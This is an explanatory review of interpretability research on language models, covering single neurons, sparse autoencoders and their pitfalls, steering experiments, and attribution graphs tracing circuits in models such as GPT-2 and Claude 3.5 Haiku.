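Gao and colleagues tried to test this more directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a direction the bridge can find. It is still unknown whether the dense model computes that direction with an equally small circuit.

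## What examining single neurons and features has shown

Most language models are dense and were not trained to be readable. The oldest way to interpret one is to pick a neuron, run a lot of text through the model and look at the passages that activate the neuron most. If the passages have something in common, the neuron may represent it, but often they have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. That neuron is obviously polysemantic, but one that seems to have a single meaning can be more misleading.

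### A neuron whose meaning changed with the text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, the top ones were about people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have had good reason to trust the pattern they found.

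Researchers showed annotators the ten sentences that most strongly activated each randomly chosen neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues got almost the same result, 82%, for random directions in the activations, which are arbitrary weighted sums of neurons. A random direction has no special role in the network, so a clear pattern in the top sentences is very weak evidence that a part stands for something. They attribute these patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest out in almost any direction resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in each are about different things.

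Some of the meaning did carry over between the Wikipedia passages and the novels. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in 27% of the neuron-word pairs tested. In 5.9% of pairs, it rose steadily in both collections or fell steadily in both. If the collections had nothing in common, this would happen in about 3% of pairs.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token may not produce the illusion, because they are more likely to behave the same way in every context. The top examples for the neurons in that study came from at least two kinds of text. The illusion is still possible for a neuron whose highest activations all occur in one kind of text.

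### Automated explanations of GPT-2's neurons

People can't inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the work in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted from the explanation alone how active the neuron would be on other passages. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

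Over 1,000 of GPT-4's explanations of neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's limitations, since people wrote better explanations and better language models produced better ones. But OpenAI also noted that a neuron may have no short explanation if it represents many things, or one thing that people have no word for.

Even the best explanations were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. For example, a neuron that supposedly stood for four-digit years was active for 1959 but not for 2003, and also in a sentence about revamping a website.

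The original score missed such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000", but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

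Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons as the explanations implied. For example, while the model completed "The year after 2023 is", they could replace a "years" neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the model relied on that neuron for the year, its answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way.

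One of their results suggests that the single neuron was the wrong unit to study. They trained weighted sums of several neurons to detect the concept in each explanation, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single neuron with the right label scored 0.60, lower than sixteen neurons chosen at random (0.69) or sixteen with the most relevant labels (0.73). As with the neuron for cats and cars, needing several neurons to detect a concept doesn't mean that those neurons interact.

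Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training a network in which very few neurons are active at once, but gave up because neurons can end up with several meanings even without superposition. In their example, a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, predicts the next word after four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for the first kind, the model predicts that word correctly and otherwise splits its prediction equally among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two kinds, the model always splits its prediction equally between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it favours the neuron with two meanings.

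### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder leaves the network as it is and looks for better units in its activations. It is a small network of its own, with an encoder and a decoder:

1. The encoder takes the list of activations x from one place in the model and computes a strength for every feature i in the dictionary: fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). It works like an ordinary layer of neurons but usually has many more outputs than inputs.
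2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the features' directions: x′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant list of numbers.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible over billions of examples:

(squared distance between x and x′) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once, and the number λ sets its weight. This version assumes that every direction has length 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiply each strength by the length of its direction, so that the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by using long directions and small strengths.

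Suppose that, in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, and that λ is 0.2. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions can rebuild the activations perfectly from feature 1 alone, with a penalty of 0.2. It could also use the two neighbouring features, but each would need a strength of 1.62, for a total penalty of 0.65. The penalty therefore favours the correct answer, but it also shrinks the strength slightly. At a strength of 0.9, the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19, compared with 0.2 at full strength.

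However, the autoencoder can't tell which features are active when different combinations produce the same activations. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. Using feature 2 alone gives a loss of 0.12, while using the two correct features gives a loss of 0.4, so the autoencoder represents the input with feature 2, even though that feature is absent.

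Slower search methods might find features more accurately, but Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because such a method might recover features that the network itself can't use. An encoder that resembles one of the network's own layers should be about as good at extracting features as the network is.

The loss rewards rebuilding the model's activations from few parts. It does not measure what the parts mean or what the model does with the activations. Researchers hope the parts will be easier for people to understand, but they have to test this separately.

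### From 512 neurons to millions of features

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. To compare features with neurons, they gave a language model an explanation of each feature or neuron and had it predict which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely to come next. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

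The BERT illusion suggests that any direction might have looked meaningful. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new features were active for a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. So the readable features in the original model depended on what it had learned in training, not only on patterns in the text. The researchers also found that a feature fitted its explanation less well when it was weakly active, which people can miss if they look only at the examples that activate it most strongly.

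Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Many features were active for the same idea in different languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. One was active for mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others were active for more abstract things, such as sarcasm and errors in code. Raising or lowering a feature's strength often changed the model's answers in a way that fitted the feature's label.

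Labelling features has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools, estimates that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 costs $1,300 with the model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Even a large dictionary doesn't capture everything in the activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations of their model's neurons with the autoencoder's version, this harmed the model's performance 21% as much as removing the layer's contribution altogether. A dictionary with 32 times as many features and a weaker sparsity penalty reduced this to 5.5%. They expect a long tail of rarer and rarer features, so each further improvement would need more of them.

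For Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Because variance measures only how much the activations change, the unexplained part could matter more or less than its size suggests. It could consist of features that a bigger dictionary would find, or of structure that no sparse sum can express.

Making the dictionary bigger has had diminishing returns. Some features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. This leaves about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million working features, so the largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of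 dead features, and some may stand for something very rare.

### Parts that change with the size of the dictionary

The features also depend on how many the researchers allow. In the model with one layer, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, one active mainly for letters and another mainly for digits. The third seemed arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it was active for strings that decoded to ordinary text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that one San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest.

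This splitting can reveal real detail, as the third base64 feature did. But the sparsity penalty also encourages features that don't match any natural division. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a small dictionary with features for two shapes and three colours, in which a blue square activates two features. A larger dictionary can instead have six features, one for each combination of shape and colour, so that a blue square needs to activate only one.

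A combined feature can lower the loss. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and that each is active with strength 1. Using both adds 2λ to the loss. A single feature that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a strength of √2, which adds about 1.41λ. In this example, the model adds the colour and the shape together without any interaction between them, but the larger dictionary still lists every combination as a separate part. With ten shapes and ten colours, it would need 100 features instead of 20.

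A similar problem is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for women's names and another for the name Lily. Both should be active for "Lily", but the dictionary is trained to use few features at once, so the first can end up active for all women's names except Lily. People would probably label it "women's names" and not notice the exception.

Grindrod also describes an argument by Leask and colleagues (2025) that no single set of features is the correct one. They found that small dictionaries of features lack some that would improve them, which suggests they are incomplete. They also found that some features of a large dictionary break down into features of a smaller one, which suggests that the large dictionary's features aren't basic units. Grindrod calls the argument "somewhat preliminary" because it rests on only two autoencoders.

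Bricken and colleagues were more optimistic in 2023. They suspected that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of very specific features, grouped into clusters of similar ones. A small dictionary would then summarize that set, and choosing the right size would matter less. This view fits the San Francisco features well, but it doesn't explain a feature with a hidden exception for Lily.

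Another response is to change how the autoencoders are trained. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) designed Matryoshka autoencoders, which sort their features into groups. The first group has to rebuild the activations alone, the first two have to do so together, and so on, so the early groups have to stay general. According to Grindrod, this reduces both absorption and needless combinations. But in his small sample of features from one of these autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B, even the most general group included a feature for a particular method of compiling computer programs.

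Dictionaries with different levels of detail can be useful for different purposes, but the number of parts in a model, and some of the apparent interactions between them, depend on which dictionary researchers choose. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. A smaller dictionary might have one feature for "the" and one for mathematical text, and researchers would then need to explain how the model combines the two. The larger dictionary represents that combination as a single feature.

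### Features that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders represent every feature as a direction, but a network may store some information in another way. For example, the transformers that learned to add on a clock face represented each number by its position on a circle. An autoencoder could find a direction for each hour, and each direction would have an accurate label, such as "8" or "7". But a list of these labels would not show the circle, which the network's method of addition depends on.

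Bolukbasi and colleagues mention another possibility, which they call a local concept. For example, sentences about mathematics may lie close together in BERT's activation space, with no direction along which sentences become steadily more mathematical.

When a feature doesn't appear to be a direction, researchers may just not have found the direction yet. Bricken and colleagues describe a case in which one team reported features that weren't directions, and Nanda and colleagues then found a different interpretation in which the features were directions. Ronge and colleagues cite a proposal by Geiger and others to allow more general kinds of parts. This would cover cases such as the circle but would also make the search harder, because there are many more possible shapes than directions.

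### Coffee, coffins and steering in Llama 3.1

Few outsiders can test Anthropic's results directly because Claude 3 Sonnet is private, so Ronge and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used public autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels generated by another language model.

Tests supported the basic results. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active for coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. This intervention is called steering.

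Other features did not match their labels:

| Label | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | Active for the letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Active for the word "exposure" in a text about photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Active in "cup of poison", but not for "coffee" on its own |
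| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Active on about 97% of all tokens |

When features had similar labels, the labels were a poor guide to how the features differed. One layer had five features related to coffee. For each, the researchers chose ten terms that should suit it especially well, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. Only two of the five features responded more strongly to their own terms than the other four did, compared with an average of one if the terms had been matched to features at random.

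Steering could also have strange effects. When the researchers slightly amplified a feature for tennis, the model named soccer instead of baseball as its favourite sport. It named tennis only when they amplified the feature more. Another coffee feature produced coffee at one strength and tea at a slightly higher one. At even higher strengths, the grammar began to break down.

Ronge and colleagues make clear that they hand-picked these examples, so the examples don't show how often features fail. In some of them, the problem seems to be the label rather than the feature. When the researchers suppressed the "coff" feature, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", as expected if the feature represents those letters. With a better label, it would be one of the more predictable parts of the model. Ronge and colleagues count such cases as failures because the aim was to find human concepts,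 but a feature for a string of letters isn't hard to understand. The climate feature is a more serious problem, because no short label seems likely to fit a feature that is active almost everywhere.

Anthropic's researchers have been fairly cautious about labels. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their features were probably not completely monosemantic, and a later Anthropic paper, quoted by Ronge and colleagues, treats automatic labels as hypotheses. The dictionaries for Llama were also much smaller than those for Claude. Grindrod points out that steering usually pushes a feature far beyond its normal strength, so odd results may reveal little about how the model ordinarily works. That doesn't explain why steering toward tennis failed at a low strength and worked at a higher one.

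Ronge and colleagues think that even a few easily found failures are concerning for safety. Someone who wants to block a dangerous topic needs to know in advance which features will work, but can't tell from the labels.

### Whether readable features refute holism about meaning

Holism about meaning is the philosophical view that words get their meanings from their relations to many other words. Grindrod and others argued that language models fit this view. A model represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, and words with similar meanings lie close together. A word can have the same meaning in two models with completely different spaces if it has the same neighbours in both, so its position itself doesn't matter.

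Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a rival account, in which each word's meaning is built from features. The meaning of "king" might consist of "masculine", "royal", "leader" and "head of family", and its distance from "queen" would simply follow from the two words' features. If so, people could study meanings one feature at a time.

One argument for this account is that the autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding features together, so the features must be their components. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild the words from a stock of them. But the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings. Rebuilding the activations from a sum of features is therefore not enough to show that the features are their components, and one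 has to look at the features themselves.

He does this for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, using the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Four features contribute noticeably. One stands for "grow" and its other forms, one for words that end in "-ing", one for verbs connected with "I" and the passage of time, and one for verbs about parts of the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well. But the first feature already contains nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the features don't break "grow" down into anything simpler.

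Grindrod also randomly sampled 25 features from Gemma 2 2B. They included salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and the rules for pilots' licences, which are unlikely to be the basic elements of other meanings. He adds that a dictionary with tens of millions of features has far more entries than the model has words, so its entries need not be fundamental.

Grindrod concludes that features are on the same level as words, not beneath them. Like words, features lie close together when they are similar, so holists can add them to the network of related meanings. This only requires that features can be counted. There is always another direction between any two, so there would be infinitely many features if every direction were a feature, but he thinks that no meaningful feature lies halfway between salt and air conditioning.

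This seems a reasonable defence of holism against one rival, but it does not establish that holism is true. Grindrod notes that the way autoencoders work fits a third view, atomism, in which each unit has its meaning independently of the others. His evidence also comes from small samples and relies on automatic labels of the kind that Ronge and colleagues found unreliable.

Holism about meaning concerns how similar meanings are to each other, while interactions concern effects on the network's output. A researcher can measure the similarity of two features by the angle between them, without running the model. But two features can interact strongly or not at all, however similar they are. Accepting or rejecting holism therefore doesn't settle whether a network can be understood piece by piece.

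### How much a good label explains

The role of a single feature is much easier to understand than that of a single neuron. In the test by Bricken and colleagues, explanations of features were right 24 percentage points more often than guessing, compared with 8 points for explanations of neurons. By that measure, using features instead of neurons removed roughly a third of the errors. Nobody has a comparable figure for a large model, and any such figure would depend on the dictionary and the test.

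The drawback is that there are many more features than neurons. The layer with 512 neurons yielded 4,096 features, and one point in Claude 3 Sonnet yielded almost 12 million, most of which nobody has examined by hand. On average, fewer than 300 of those features are active on any single token, and their contributions at that point in the model simply add up.

A label also describes when a part is active better than it describes what the part does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron active for full stops, which might make the next word start with a capital letter or help the model count sentences. Its top examples would look the same in both cases. Ronge and colleagues report that in Claude 3 Sonnet, too, how strongly a feature was active predicted the effect of removing it much less well than an estimate that accounted for its influence on the output.

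A label also does not explain why a part became active on a particular input, which depends on earlier layers, or how later layers use it in combination with other parts. Even accurate labels for every active feature would not show which of them interact in later layers.

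## What tracing connections between features has shown

Researchers have to trace the connections between active features to learn how they lead to an output. The first such studies in language models traced connections between larger parts, mainly attention heads, to find the circuit behind one narrow task.

### Two early circuits made of attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 144 attention heads, and the researchers found a circuit of 26 that does most of the work. Its main steps are:

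1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Later heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes what the next group of heads looks for.
3. That group, the name movers, attends to the name that occurs only once and copies it to the output.

A name mover can copy either name, and the heads in the second step determine which one, so its effect on the answer depends strongly on other heads. People can still follow the circuit because these interactions form a short chain between a few groups of heads, each with one function.

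The full circuit is more complicated. Some of its heads make the right answer less likely, and others take over only when researchers remove the name movers. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of the same circuit in more detail, including its redundant paths and the features that carry information between heads. Heads may also be too coarse a unit of analysis. When researchers split the heads' outputs into features with sparse autoencoders, the circuit appeared to rely on whether a name came before or after the word "and", rather than on the names' positions, as it had seemed before.

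Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried a similar approach on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and again found a fairly small set of important heads and feed-forward layers. Some heads attended to the correct letter and copied it, and they seemed to recognise it partly by its place in the list, for example as the second item. The method thus located important parts of a large model, but the explanation of what the heads did held only partly when random letters replaced the usual labels.

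### How to build an attribution graph

Large parts such as attention heads play many unrelated roles, so later studies trace connections between features. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and by how much, on one input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs.

The first step is to replace the model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one place in a model, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output as a sum of a few features. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature is active only if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.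 The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

When the transcoder replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model, the model gave the same top prediction as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong, as well as easy ones, on which it was at least 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors on it as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

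The researchers also copy the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors from the original model's run on the same prompt and hold them fixed. An attention pattern is the set of proportions in which a head draws on the different tokens. The resulting model reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the error nodes make up any difference, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

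With everything else fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

effect = (strength of the first feature) × (weight between the two).

The weight covers all direct routes, both through the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. The effects on a feature add up to its weighted sum. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 1.5 from feature A, 1.2 from feature B and −0.2 from an error node. The sum is 2.5, so the feature is active.

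All the arrows in the graph are additive, but A and B still interact. The sum would be 1.0 without A and 1.3 without B, both below the threshold, so removing either one would make the feature inactive. If an active feature outputs its full sum, the interaction is 2.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.5, which is the whole output. A reader can add up the arrows to see why the feature was active on this prompt, but needs another calculation to see what would happen without one of its inputs.

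Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the researchers group related features by hand. For example, when the 18-layer model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group" to "NDAG", three features were active on the word "Digital", each for a different use of the word. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

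In the last step, the researchers test the graph against the original model by suppressing or amplifying a group of features and checking whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making such graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

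The graph suggests that the model used both a two-step route through Texas and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals, and together with the Texas features these promote "Austin".

The test results were mostly consistent with this. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker but the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model named something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This last result is especially convincing because a memorised link from Dallas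 to Austin would not lead to Sacramento.

It remains unclear how much the "Texas" and "capital" features interact. Suppose the Texas features add 2 to the scores of Austin and Houston, and the capital features add 2 to the scores of Austin and Sacramento. Austin then scores 4 and the other two cities score 2 each, so Austin ranks first without any interaction between the two groups of features. Austin could also rank first because some other feature becomes active only when both groups are active. Suppressing one group at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

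The example also shows that a feature's role can vary between prompts while its meaning stays the same. One of the Texas features is active for text about law and government in Texas. Its legal side is irrelevant to the question about Dallas but could matter in another prompt.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition gives a clearer view of how features combine, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found several paths that work in parallel. One uses the last digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. The others estimate the size of the answer, for instance as near 92, and combining these results gives 95.

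The path for the last digit contains a "lookup table" feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The network needs such features because each feature adds up its inputs. A feature that detected sums of 5 directly from the two digits would need a weighted sum above 0 for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two weighted sums have the same total as the ones for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four numbers in the same positions. At least one of the weighted sums for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore also be above 0, so the feature would also be active for a sum other than 5. To avoid this, the network needs an intermediate layer of features that recognise particular combinations, much as it needs a hidden layer to compute exclusive or.

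The paths are fairly independent, much like the parts of Simon's nearly decomposable systems. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the path for the last digit weakened, but the estimate of size was mostly unaffected. The model then answered 98, which has the right first digit and the wrong last one.

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied, but the paths were only sometimes as separate as in addition. Even with addition, the researchers made mistakes when they relied only on ordinary text. For example, they mistook the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" for a feature for answers that end in 5. These usually occur together, but the feature represents a combination of inputs, not a result. Such errors can be found in addition by checking a table of 10,000 cases, but most topics have no such table.

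### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective and does not come from a test with a fixed standard. The published examples are from that quarter, and each covers only a small part of what the model does on the prompt.

There are more precise figures for particular steps:

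| What was measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Error in the transcoder's version of the feed-forward outputs | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Average number of active features per token | 88 and 235 |
| Influence on the output that leads back to the input and not to error nodes, in a representative graph | 61% |
| The same graph on a score that gives partial credit | 80% |
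| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |

A correlation of 0.72 is high enough for the graphs to be useful for generating hypotheses, but they are less reliable over longer spans of layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the version used to build the graph, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

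The tests on individual examples are also easier to pass than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, pushed them to the opposite of their normal values, and chose the range of layers where this had the greatest effect. Their procedure also holds the earlier layers fixed, so some of the predicted effects on other features are guaranteed to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

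The error nodes sometimes hide the computation of interest. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Tracing showed that features related to refusal were active, but not what had activated them.

The graphs can also miss causes that depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, while an invented name such as Michael Batkin does not. The model answers a question about Jordan partly because these features are inactive, but a graph normally includes only active features. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and there is no obvious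 way to find the important ones without first guessing what to compare.

Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is how complex the mechanisms behind even simple responses are. They write that faithfully describing these mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". A much smaller, less faithful graph was still enough to predict that swapping the model's Texas features for California ones would make it answer Sacramento.

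### Why attention heads attend where they do

Holding attention fixed leaves out one of the model's main kinds of interaction. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", models usually predict "Sally" because of an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word after it. The attribution graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", but it doesn't show that the head attended there because of the word "Aunt".

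This can hide a large interaction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the head gives "Sally" 80% of its attention when the word before "Sally" matches the current word, and 10% otherwise. If copying "Sally" with full attention would add 5 to the score for "Sally", the head adds 4 with the match and 0.5 without it. If "Sally" isn't in the text, the head adds nothing in either case. The interaction between "Sally" and the match is 4 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = 3.5, which is most of the effect, but the graph credits all 4 to "Sally".

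In more complicated cases, researchers can't fill the gap from general knowledge. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose answer (B), 1945. According to the graph, it said "B" because of a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but this doesn't explain how it recognised 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found three features by hand that seem to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these were crucial, but the rest of their explanation is conjecture. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that other methods for tracing circuits of features have had the same limitation.

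Explaining attention requires looking at how a head divides it among positions. At each position, the head computes two lists of numbers, a query, which represents the information to look for, and a key, which represents the information available there to match. The dot product of one position's query and another's key is the attention score between them, and a higher score means more attention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the induction head in these terms. A query from the word X has a high score with a key from a position just after an earlier X, because a head in an earlier layer has copied information about each word to the position after it.

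Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through such pairs of features and add the results to attribution graphs. If the query and the key are both sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs, in which each pair contributes

(strength of the query feature) × (strength of the key feature) × (weight for the pair).

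A pair of features contributes nothing if either feature is absent, so its contribution is purely an interaction, and no description of single features can replace it. The number of pairs also grows quickly. With 200 active features at each of two positions, one attention head has 40,000 pairs for those two positions alone, and most models have hundreds of heads or more. If several heads share a task, the pattern may not be visible in any one of them.

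The practical question is how many of these pairs matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a small number of readable components in the space that queries and keys share, and identifies some for categories of meaning and for features that bind pieces of information together. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of text, as researchers already do for features. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes replacing attention layers with "multitoken transcoders", in which each feature has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. This may give better units for describing what attention moves, but the patterns still come from the original model and need an explanation.

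### Why a graph for one prompt doesn't explain the model

An attribution graph covers one input, and a different prompt may use different features and connections. A single list of connections that holds for all inputs would be much more useful. The weight between two transcoder features through the residual stream is the same for every prompt, so these weights seem to provide such a list. But when Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no apparent relation to games.

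Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trace this problem to superposition. When features overlap, the weights between them overlap too, so a useful connection between two features creates unintended connections between others, which they call interference weights.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is an example. Its network should pass each feature through unchanged, so the weight from each feature should be 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature. But of the 20 weights between different features, ten are 0.31 and ten are −0.81. Someone who read the weights as a wiring diagram would conclude that each feature strongly suppresses two others, but the weights between different features serve no purpose.

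Interference weights in toy models also vary by chance. When Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. In a more complicated toy model, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so researchers couldn't separate them by ignoring the small ones.

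A more reliable test is to remove a weight and see whether the network gets worse. But 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, far too many to test. A method that needs less computation gives more importance to connections between features that are often active together. This made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret, but it overlooks connections that matter because one feature keeps another from becoming active. Olah and colleagues present their note as preliminary and ask readers to have little confidence in its claims, but they suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining how a whole model works.

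*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) demonstrated the problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. The model's strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token is to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but it does little harm because other parts of the model counteract it.

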